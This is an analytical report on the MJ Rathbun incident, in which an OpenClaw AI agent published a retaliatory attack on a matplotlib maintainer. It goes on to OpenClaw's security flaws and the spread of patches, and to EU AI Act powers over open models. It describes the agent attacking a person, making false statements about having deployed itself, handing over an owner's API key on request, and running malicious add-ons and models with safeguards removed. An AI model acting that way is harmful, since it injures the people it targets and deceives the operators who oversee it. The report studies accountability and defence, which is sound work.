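The operator ran the agent on a virtual machine, a simulated computer closed off from the rest of the system. This protected the operator's personal files from the agent but did not protect the people it wrote about. If the operator was renting the machine from a cloud company, that company could have turned it off, but outsiders didn't know whether a cloud company was involved.

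GitHub was the one company everybody could identify. It hosted the account, the pull request and the agent's blog. *Getting deleted from GitHub* describes how a suspension took down its author's websites along with their code, so by suspending the agent's account, GitHub could probably have both removed the attack and cut off the agent's access to other projects. The operator could have opened a new account or moved the blog to another host, but a suspension on the first day would still have stopped the pull requests for a while. The matplotlib maintainers could only close the pull request and lock its discussion. They had no control over the blog.

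The operator could have stopped the agent at any time but left it running for six days. They say they did not read the attack before the agent published it. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator says they replied only "you should act more professional". On other occasions, when it mentioned a comment on its work, they had usually told it to reply without asking them.

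In a later comment on GitHub, the agent asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", meaning a line in its standing instructions. This operator could have shut down the virtual machine, taken away the agent's GitHub login, or required it to get approval before publishing, any of which would have worked without the agent's cooperation.

### Finding the operator

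In his first post, Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked. Because anyone could have claimed to be the operator, he later suggested that the person send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, to prove that they controlled the account.

Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era* considers the operator's eventual statement genuine for a similar reason: whoever posted it had access to the agent's GitHub account. This access is good evidence that the poster controlled the agent in mid-February, but it does not prove that the rest of the statement is true or reveal the poster's name.

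Shambaugh overstated the difficulty when he wrote in his first post that finding the computer behind such an agent was "impossible" in practice. He later gave Weiss (2026) a possible method, reported in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. A court order to GitHub might produce an email address, a second order to Google might connect that address to something else, and so on until one led to a person. An operator who had used false details at every step might still avoid being identified.

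A victim also needs legal grounds to get those orders. Shambaugh had called the post defamatory in February, but told Weiss in March that he did not think it was libellous. Some of its claims were false but not seriously damaging, and some of the damaging ones were technically true. For instance, he had turned the agent away because it was an AI, which would have been discrimination against a person. A case like this could therefore fail before anyone learned the operator's name, and Shambaugh expects courts to take years even when they act.

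He also found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt. Amateur investigators could have followed such clues faster than a court. They could also have accused the wrong person and exposed them to a public attack like the one on Shambaugh.

### How much the agent did on its own

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered the attack, or expected it and approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. These are personal estimates by the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence for each.

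The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against a human impostor, who would have had to keep posting at regular intervals for two and a half days. They are much weaker evidence on whether the operator ordered the attack, because it took only an hour or two, and Shambaugh accepts that someone could have steered the agent for part of the time. The agent also researched Shambaugh and produced posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have written them by hand, but the operator could still have requested them with a one-line prompt.

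Other evidence bears more directly on who made the decision. The agent apologised and did not attack anyone else, which would be odd if its operator had wanted to cause trouble. It also wrote that its instruction to stop arguing with maintainers came only after the matplotlib dispute. But in the same exchange it claimed to have deployed itself and written that instruction itself, so Shambaugh puts little weight on what it said there.

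However, the operator could message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and the only available logs cover the agent's activity on GitHub. The operator may have invented the whole statement. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread, which would have given an operator a financial motive. Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably created it to profit from the attention.

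The agent's personality file may explain why it carried out an attack that nobody ordered. The file, SOUL.md, describes in plain English the character an OpenClaw agent should adopt, and the agent can edit it. The version the operator published described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, push back against bullying and not "stand down" when it was right. It also included the rule "Don't be an asshole", and there was no sign of a jailbreak.

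Shambaugh divides his 75% between two versions of events. Either the operator wrote a combative file and should have foreseen trouble, or the agent made the file more combative by editing it. He thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. The operator says they do not know when the instructions about standing down and free speech appeared.

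Some journalists were more sceptical. Before the operator's statement, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* concluded that nobody could tell from public information whether MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found a template on the agent's blog, with blanks for what it had learned that day, and took it as a sign that someone had told the agent to write in this style. The operator later confirmed telling it to blog often and reflect on its work. Those instructions explain why the agent had a blog and treated small events as important, but not why it attacked someone.

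The evidence supports Shambaugh's ranking of the three possibilities. The gap between his 75% and 20% estimates may be too wide, because it depends a good deal on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious reason to deny giving the order.

Who had chosen to write the post would have made little difference to someone responding on the first night. GitHub could remove it in any case, and Shambaugh would have had the same difficulty finding the person responsible. If an agent was running, only its operator could shut it down. If a human was posing as an agent, that person could go on posting until GitHub closed the account.

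The answer matters more for preventing a repeat. A careless operator can rewrite the personality file or start approving posts before they are published, but a malicious one has to be deterred by the risk of being caught. One reader of Shambaugh's blog objected to his view that the distinction hardly matters, arguing that people can pass off deliberate abuse as a malfunction. That is a good reason to hold operators responsible in both cases, so that blaming the agent doesn't excuse them.

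### Removing the post and repairing a reputation

Stopping the agent did not take its attack offline, and neither had its earlier apology. Someone who followed a link straight to the attack might never have seen the apology.

Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. This made sense because the account's history was the source of the 59-hour finding, and without the original post, readers would have had to take his word for what was in it. But leaving the post online also meant that people could still read it and side with the agent. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw did so, usually where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog instead of to his own description of events or the full discussion.

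GitHub might have met both needs by blocking the account from posting and leaving its pages up with a notice about the dispute. A victim who was less confident of winning the argument might reasonably prefer deletion, after saving a copy as evidence. Deletion would not remove copies on other sites, such as the long passages Shambaugh quoted on his own blog to answer the attack.

Repairing a reputation takes longer because it depends on what other people believe. Shambaugh worried that a future employer might ask a chatbot to assess his job application, and the chatbot would find the post and report that he was prejudiced. He spent hours on the day of the attack drafting his own account so that anyone searching for his name would find it too. He later wrote that this had worked "for now".

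The operator did little to help. Shambaugh had spent most of a week publicly explaining how the agent had harmed him before the operator apologized. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology, which began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

### How Ars Technica corrected its false quotations

On Friday 13 February the well-known technology news site Ars Technica reported on the attack and attributed several sentences to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. This was the second set of false statements about him to appear online.

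Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* how Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, explained the error. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog. When the tool failed, Edwards asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase that went into the article as Shambaugh's own words. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI systems from reading it, and he suspected the problem began there.

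Shambaugh pointed out the error on his blog, and Ars Technica took the article down the same Friday, according to 404 Media. (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* dates the removal to Sunday, when an explanation appeared.) In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the false quotations "a serious failure of our standards" and said a check of recent work had found no others. Fisher also apologised to Shambaugh. Edwards took full responsibility that day and said the article's other author was not to blame.

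By the end of the month Ars Technica had dismissed Edwards. It had also promised readers a guide to how it uses AI, which it published on 22 April as *Our newsroom AI policy* (2026).

Until Sunday afternoon, the retracted article's address led to an error page, so readers could not tell what had been wrong with it. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction, because he feared people would conclude that the agent's attack had never happened. But Ars Technica removed its false statements within hours, whereas the agent's post was still up days later.

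The difference was that Ars Technica had an editor Shambaugh could complain to, a written rule against what had happened, and a reputation its readers could damage. Technology had little to do with it, since both pages were on websites that somebody could edit. Ars Technica's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh described the episode as an example of accountability working as it should.

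Accountability also fell unevenly on the two people involved. Edwards, who made a mistake while ill and admitted it under their own name, lost their job. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names Edwards in its first sentence. The operator, who left the agent running for six days after it attacked a stranger, has not been publicly identified and has faced no known penalty.

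### Relying on public attention

Publicity helped Shambaugh by bringing him Lehmann's method for analysing the agent's activity and by spreading his side of the story. It probably also persuaded the operator to come forward, since they complained about "the mob" in their statement.

The coverage did not get the agent stopped quickly, and may have kept it running. Shambaugh suspects that once the story went viral, the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it. The coverage also led to Ars Technica's false quotations. Like Shambaugh, reporters could not find the operator. 404 Media wrote to an email address that seemed to belong to the account and got no reply, and MIT Technology Review also failed to reach the operator after the statement appeared.

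Shambaugh was also unusually well placed to defend himself. "I think I totally got lucky in this case", he told Weiss. He had experimented with AI agents and was following OpenClaw, so he never feared that an obsessive human had written the post and might come after him. The agent's website also identified it as an AI. He had already frozen his credit reports and had his personal details removed from data brokers' records. He was free to spend hours on a reply that day, and could explain the technical details to reporters.

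The story was also the first Shambaugh knew of in which an agent retaliated like this, and its target worked on software that millions of people use. Journalists are unlikely to cover the hundredth such attack on a school librarian or the treasurer of a sports club. Shambaugh warned that "the next thousand people won't be ready", and one person running a hundred agents could attack that many.

A less prepared victim could not count on the same help. They might not realise that software had written the post, and a public reply could draw more readers to it. Their best option would probably be to save a copy of the post and report the account to the site hosting it. If the agent then published the same attack elsewhere, they would have to report it again to the new host.

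## Patching OpenClaw on machines nobody controls centrally

OpenClaw's maintainers fixed a serious security flaw in late January 2026, less than two weeks before the MJ Rathbun agent, which ran on the software, attacked Shambaugh. Within days of the fix, national authorities began telling users to install it. But every operator had to install it separately, and on 9 February, 78% of the copies in one scan still carried names that the project had dropped in January.

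### How OpenClaw works

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built the first version of OpenClaw as a weekend project called WhatsApp Relay. He launched it as Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. Three days later it became OpenClaw.

The owner installs OpenClaw on a laptop, a home computer or a rented server and connects it to a language model. A program called the gateway passes messages between the model, the owner's chat apps and the agent's tools, which can read files, run commands and send email. The owner manages all of this from a control page in a web browser.

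*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that the agent needs its owner's login details and access keys to act for them. Anyone who takes over the gateway can therefore get into the owner's other accounts. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Cruz describes asking a test copy for the key to its Anthropic account. The agent searched the machine until it found the key and handed it over.

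Within about two months, the project had more than 100,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, and by May it had 360,000. In April OpenClaw claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Steinberger had warned that "most non-techies should not install this".

### The flaw and its fix

The public catalogue of software flaws lists this one as CVE-2026-25253. If an owner who had logged in to the control page clicked a malicious link, the page could send an attacker the owner's access token, which works like a password. The attacker could then change the agent's settings and run commands on the owner's machine.

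This worked even on copies that accepted no connections from the internet, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. The fixed version prompts the owner to confirm any new gateway address, according to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-G8P2-7WF7-98MQ* (2026).

The fix came in version 2026.1.29, whose number suggests a release on 29 January. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026) dates the patches for this flaw and four others to between 20 and 30 January. NIST's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) shows that the US government's vulnerability database published the flaw on 1 February, and the project's advisory followed on 2 February. Releasing the fix first gave operators a few days' start on attackers, but only if they updated before learning how urgent it was.

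The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026), also published on 2 February, told users to patch immediately. The centre then knew of no attacks using the flaw. On 5 February, China's National Vulnerability Database issued a broader warning about default and improper settings, according to CGTN (2026). On 12 February, the Dutch data protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw and similar agents at all, PPC Land reports.

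China's computer emergency response agency issued another alert on 10 March (Liao and Chen, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, 2026). The next day, the vulnerability database published guidelines telling users to install official updates and limit their exposure to the internet, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12): MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026).

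The Belgian centre also pointed out that a patch does not undo an earlier break-in. An attacker who has copied an owner's keys can keep using them even after the update, until the owner replaces them.

Installing one update did not keep a machine up to date for long. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April. In the last 12 days of February, 150 of them arrived while the maintainers were still merging patches for the previous 73. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) puts the total at 602 by 15 May, an average of almost six a day.

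The number partly reflects how many researchers were looking, and the flaws ranged from minor to critical. BeyondMachines reports that version 2026.2.14 alone fixed 67 issues listed by Germany's cybersecurity agency, one of them rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity. An operator who installed the January fix and then stopped updating would have missed the fix for that flaw, released about two weeks later.

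### What the maintainers could do

The maintainers published fixes, warned users and changed what the software allowed. For example, the first release under the OpenClaw name removed an option to run the gateway without a password or token. But such a change reaches an existing copy only when its operator updates it, and operators can still weaken the protection by choosing a weak password. Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a".

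Sources disagree about how far OpenClaw's default settings were to blame for making so many copies reachable by strangers. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* blames a default that accepts connections from other machines. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, which defends the software, replies that this default applies only to installations that use Docker, a tool for running software in a packaged environment. The ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same machine.

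Censys also describes local access as the default, so many owners probably exposed their agents deliberately, because they wanted to reach them from anywhere and a public address was easier to set up than a private network.

The maintainers had more direct control over ClawHub, the project's registry of add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. Each skill combines a script with plain-language directions for the agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can upload one, according to *VeriGrey* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them. The maintainers can remove such a skill from ClawHub, but this does not delete it from machines that already have it, a problem Civitai also had with its banned models.

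Malicious add-ons are also hard to identify. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that 78% of ClawHub's add-ons had no stars or comments, so other users' opinions seldom help. About 85% of the add-ons they could read showed signs of needing powerful access to the owner's machine or accounts, which makes a request for such access a poor warning sign.

Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* identifies 179 add-ons that download unsigned, password-protected programs from GitHub. The passwords can keep scanners from inspecting the programs. The owner may not have chosen the add-on, because one of the most popular add-ons lets an agent find and install others by itself. Until version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw also let an operator continue an installation after the security scan had failed, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026).

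OpenClaw's maintainers had no central way to patch other people's copies or shut them all down, according to a VentureBeat article reposted by nextcoreenews (2026). Most administrators had not updated by March, according to the same article.

Cloud companies could have reached many of these operators. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) traced 2,500 internet addresses running the software and found 98.6% of them on commercial hosting. DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent together accounted for almost three-quarters. These companies could have warned their customers or, in an emergency, blocked outside connections to the control page.

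### What the scans counted

SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates organisations' security, searched the whole internet for OpenClaw's control pages, which it recognised by their icons, security certificates and domain names. It published its results on 9 February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 28,663 addresses with exposed control pages and 12,812 copies open to remote takeover. The second number is 45% of the first.

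That percentage mixes counts of copies and addresses, and one address can host several copies. The firm found 40,214 copies in all, so the share of copies open to takeover was 32%. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 63% of deployments were "vulnerable", which presumably includes weaknesses other than remote takeover.

The firm's count of 12,812 vulnerable copies may be too low. In the same scan, 39.5% of the 40,214 copies carried the name Clawdbot and 38.5% the name Moltbot. According to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, versions with those names are older than the January fixes. If so, about 31,000 copies lacked the fix for CVE-2026-25253. The firm may have counted only copies whose weakness it could confirm from outside.

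"Exposed" means that a stranger can reach the control page over the internet. Most of the exposed copies that Censys found still required a token for access. "Vulnerable" means that a copy has a known flaw, usually because it is out of date. An exposed copy may be fully patched, and CVE-2026-25253 could affect a copy that no scanner could detect.

Other counts of exposed copies range from about 17,500 to almost half a million. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives one of the later counts.

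| Source | Date in 2026 | Copies | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Control pages titled Clawdbot or Moltbot |
| *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | 3 February | About 17,500 | Control pages with any of the three names |
| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | All copies seen on the default port over 13 days |
| Infosecurity Magazine | 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard's matches |
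| CyberDesserts | 31 March | 63,070 | Copies that Censys had just confirmed as live |
| nextcoreenews | March | Almost 500,000 | A live search of Censys data during an interview |

Growth explains part of the range. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Its search also left out copies that already had the OpenClaw name.

The methods also differ. Cruz checked only port 18789, the numbered channel where OpenClaw normally accepts connections. But *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found 47% of copies there, so a scan limited to that port could miss more than half. On the other hand, a total built up over 13 days includes copies that went offline before the end.

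Both March figures came from Censys data, but one is about eight times the other, and growth cannot explain the gap. CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had identified as running OpenClaw and had scanned since 30 March. The search during the interview was probably looser and may have included old records or other software.

These scans missed copies behind a home router or a private tunnel, which is how cautious owners are supposed to run OpenClaw. OpenClaw's claim of three million users may be inflated, and several people can share a copy, but the figure suggests that the scans found only a small share of installations.

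### How quickly operators updated

The names on the control pages give a rough idea of how fast people moved to newer versions. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found the OpenClaw name on 8.8% of the copies it covered on 3 February. Six days later, SecurityScorecard's scan, which used different methods, found it on 22%. Some of that increase came from new users, who would normally install the latest version, so fewer existing operators had updated than the figures suggest.

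Cruz offers a better comparison, because the security firm Bitsight repeated the same scan every day. The number of Clawdbot copies fell, as one would expect if people were updating the software or abandoning it. But the number of Moltbot copies was still rising in February, although the project had used that name for only three days. Cruz could not find the reason. Old tutorials or ready-made server images may have kept supplying the outdated version, in which case people were installing software with a known flaw faster than others were removing it.

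SecurityScorecard's figures also show why a falling percentage can mislead. Penligent cites a later reading of 42,900 addresses and 15,200 vulnerable copies, which matches the 35.4% in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. Measured against addresses, the share fell from 45%, but the number of vulnerable copies rose by about 2,400. If the 42,900 were actually copies, the share rose from 32%.

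Jeremy Turner, the firm's head of threat intelligence, said exposure is usually highest in the first scan after a flaw becomes known and then declines. OpenClaw's exposure grew instead, because new users arrived faster than old ones secured their copies.

The available counts don't reliably show that exposure fell between February and the end of March. CyberDesserts compares the 63,070 copies with a SecurityScorecard figure of 135,000 from February and credits the drop to patching, firewalls and safer settings. But the two figures come from different scanners, and the other March count is much larger. Even a real drop would be weak evidence of patching, because operators can leave the count by closing the port without fixing anything, and those who install every update are still counted if they leave the port open.

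To measure how fast a patch spreads, researchers would need to scan the same machines repeatedly and record which version each was running. None of these scans did that, although it seems possible. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* notes that some file names on the control page change with every release, so a scanner can often identify the version without logging in.

### Why a safer model is harder to spread than a patch

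The owner of a vulnerable OpenClaw copy is the person most likely to suffer from the flaw. They could lose their email, their money or their employer's source code, and the fix removes nothing they want. Even so, many owners had not installed it after weeks of warnings, probably because they had not heard the warnings, had forgotten the agent was running or did not want to risk breaking something.

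Users may have a reason to decline a correction to model weights, as many users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 declined its successors. Someone who runs an altered GLM-5.3 because it no longer refuses requests would gain nothing from a version with stronger refusals, however often the publisher warned them. A safer model would therefore probably spread less readily than OpenClaw's patches have.

Correcting a model is also less precise than patching software. The OpenClaw maintainers added a confirmation step to a control page, and anyone can check that it works. Retraining a model changes many weights at once and may make it worse at something else, so a user with honest purposes might have good reasons to keep the old version.

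Corrections to both software and models spread best when they protect the person who has to install them. A company that runs a therapy chatbot on an open-weight model would probably welcome a version that handles suicidal users better. A warning to the operator achieves less when the correction mainly protects strangers. If OpenClaw's maintainers had released a version that required approval before an agent published anything, MJ Rathbun's operator might well have declined the update.

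An unpatched copy of OpenClaw becomes more dangerous to its owner over time, which should eventually push some owners to update. Publishing a fix helps attackers find the flaw, since they can study what changed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that public attack code existed for each of the three serious flaws that SecurityScorecard listed. Owners of old model weights don't face the same pressure, because the file works as well as it did on the day they downloaded it.

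### Automatic updates

If OpenClaw copies had installed security fixes automatically, most of the delay in spreading the January fix might have been avoided. Automatic updates would have reached owners who never read a warning and agents that nobody was watching. They also suit software with almost six advisories a day. The Belgian centre advised installing updates "after thorough testing", which a hobbyist will not do, though a company's security team may manage it.

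Whoever sends an automatic update can run new code on every machine that accepts it. OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* warns that one compromised developer account could put a backdoor on hundreds of thousands of machines. Any update carries this risk, but automatic installation removes the delay in which somebody might notice. A 404 Media article on the software's flaws reported that someone who takes over a trusted developer's account also inherits that developer's reputation.

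While Steinberger was renaming OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, to Moltbot, attackers seized the old names of its GitHub and X accounts within seconds. He soon got them back, according to Cruz. If thousands of copies had been fetching updates automatically from the old GitHub address, the attackers might have been able to send them malicious code.

Digital signatures would reduce this danger. The maintainers would sign each release with a secret key kept apart from their GitHub account, and every copy would reject an update without a valid signature. Requiring two maintainers to sign would protect against the theft of one key. The maintainers could also send each release to a small share of users first to limit the damage from a bad one, though this would delay an urgent fix for everyone else.

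Signatures do not limit what the legitimate maintainers can do. The maintainers could remove a feature that people rely on, or send a version that will not start, so an automatic updater can also serve as the kill switch that OpenClaw lacked. Shambaugh might have welcomed a kill switch in February, but an owner who chose self-hosted software to avoid depending on a company might feel that it takes away the main benefit.

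Owners could keep some of their independence if OpenClaw installed security fixes automatically by default but let them turn this off. Companies that test updates would probably turn it off, and so would anyone who wanted to keep a dangerous agent running. The owners who kept automatic updates would mostly be people who had never changed the setting, who are also the most likely to miss a security warning.

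## What local law can order

Governments can impose large fines on companies that ignore regulators, which gives them leverage that software maintainers and model publishers lack. An OpenClaw owner, for example, can turn off automatic updates without penalty. In 2026 the European Union gained two powers under its AI Act that might work against openly distributed AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The Act also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

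### How the Commission can ask for a withdrawal

The first power covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask a model's provider, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market, to meet its ordinary duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

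*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes an escalating sequence of enforcement steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, starts by asking for documents. If those are not enough, or if the Act's panel of scientists raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission can request measures, and a provider that refuses them risks a fine.

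The Commission can skip some of these steps. The dialogue is optional, and Article 93 requires an evaluation only for requests to reduce a systemic risk, roughly a danger on the scale of the whole EU market. A request to withdraw a model only has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, in case the provider challenged the request in court.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it for an evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did. If the weights are open, the evaluators can download the model and start testing it the same day, but they would still need the provider's cooperation to see its training records and internal test results.

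Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

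The same regulation also lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. This is the nearest EU equivalent to the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the Commission would need evidence that, at first sight, showed a breach of the AI Act, so it could not use this power against a dangerous model that complied with the Act.

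The AI Office is unlikely to start with its strongest powers. It has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1, generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### What "withdrawal" and "recall" mean in the Act

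Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure aiming to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It defines recall as any measure aiming to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once others are using it. These definitions would suit a faulty appliance, which a shop can stop selling and a customer can send back. A user cannot return a model file in the same way, because sending it back leaves the original on the user's machine.

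The definitions also refer to AI systems, while Article 93 refers to models. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Commission would presumably give the defined terms the same meaning for models, but a provider could dispute this.

The word "aiming" may matter more. If a recall is any measure that aims to disable existing copies, a publisher could argue that it had complied with the Commission's request by posting a notice asking everyone to delete the file, even if every copy kept running. A stricter reading would require the publisher to disable copies it cannot reach, and a court would probably be reluctant to uphold a fine for failing to do so.

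The Act exempts open-source publishers from some of its other duties. If the licence lets anyone use, alter and share the model, and the weights are public, the publisher does not have to write the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and customers. Such a publisher also does not have to appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. Open-source publishers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

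This relief does not extend to models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. By that estimate, training Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Publishers of the most capable open-weight models are therefore likely to have the same duties as publishers of closed ones. Article 93 has no exemption for open models of any size, but the publisher of a smaller model may have nobody in Europe to receive the request.

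### An order against a foreign publisher

Suppose a company outside the EU with €200 million in turnover publishes the weights of a capable model. Within a week, a second repository hosts a copy, nine companies are selling access (as happened with GLM-5.2), and users have posted versions with the safeguards removed. Two months later, the Commission concludes that the model gives serious help to people attacking hospital networks and asks the company to withdraw and recall it.

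The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are inside or outside the Union, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so the company's location is no legal defence. In practice, its response depends on whether it wants to do business in Europe. If it has European customers, it would probably delete its own copy of the weights, close its hosted service to Europeans and post a warning.

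If the company has no customers or property in Europe, it could ignore the request. The maximum fine would be €15 million, since that is more than three per cent of its turnover (€6 million). The Commission would then have to collect the money in another country, and courts rarely enforce the penalties of foreign regulators. An unpaid fine might matter if the company later wanted to sell in Europe.

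Even a cooperative company could not remove the mirrors, and Article 93 gives the Commission no direct power over them. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a repository that stores someone else's model is not that model's provider. The people who removed the safeguards are probably not providers either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who alters a model generally becomes a provider only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards cheaply, so that alteration would surely fall far below the threshold.

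The publisher might instead have tried to avoid the Act by excluding Europe in its licence. Under the guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans can then count as the provider. The Commission could deal with that nearby company, but it still could not reach the mirrors or the private users.

A request to the publisher would not bind the operators of existing copies. A European hospital or bank would probably stop using the model after an official warning, because its lawyers and insurers would insist, but people using the model to attack hospitals would continue.

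The outcome would look much like Runway's withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5, except that the Commission could usefully publish its reasons. A host that kept the model would then have to justify ignoring them.

Acting before publication would achieve far more. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before releasing the weights, and in such a gap an interim order could keep a model from spreading if the company obeyed it. But the Commission would need to know about the danger by then and have evidence of a breach, and most outside testing of an open-weight model starts only once the weights are available.

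### What the ban on nudification tools covers

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Nobody may put such systems on the EU market, bring them into service there or use them, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The legal text is narrower than the Commission's description, and its limits matter a lot for open models.

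The clearest targets are tools made to generate sexualized deepfakes. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a typical site, where a user signs up with an email address, needs only an ordinary portrait and gets the first few pictures free. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering a system intended to generate such material, so an authority does not have to find a victim before acting.

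The ban also covers some general image generators. A provider breaks it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without "significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse. Grok would probably have failed this test in December 2025. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) advises developers of image, video and audio models to filter training data and to screen requests and results.

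The regulation's recitals, or introductory notes, treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely, so a single jailbreak would not by itself make a generator illegal. The recitals also limit the ban to realistic depictions, which excludes cartoons, and allow medical uses and images made with the person's explicit consent.

### Open models, adapters and private users

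The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from its list of prohibited practices, which includes the nudification ban. Under the recitals, when someone gets around a safeguard, the provider has to take only those corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". A publisher therefore should not have to repair copies it cannot reach, but it does have to include reasonable safeguards before release.

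Many open image models may fall short of that. Most of the image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested complied, unmodified, with a plain request to undress a woman. The publishers could argue that the ban covers systems and that they released only models. If a court agreed, responsibility would pass to whoever added the interface, such as the developer of a Hugging Face Space.

Adapters are harder to classify. Training one from scratch may count as a significant technical modification, but the regulation does not define the term, so it is unclear whether loading a ready-made one with a few clicks also counts. An adapter made for undressing people in images clearly has a prohibited purpose, but it may not be an "AI system" because the file does nothing until someone combines it with a generator.

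In October, the policy brief *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) recommended that the rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 and could still clarify these points. If it treated a generator and a popular adapter as one foreseeable combination, many publishers would have to do more. Because publishers cannot stop people from making new adapters, that reading might in effect require them to train models that cannot generate realistic nudity at all.

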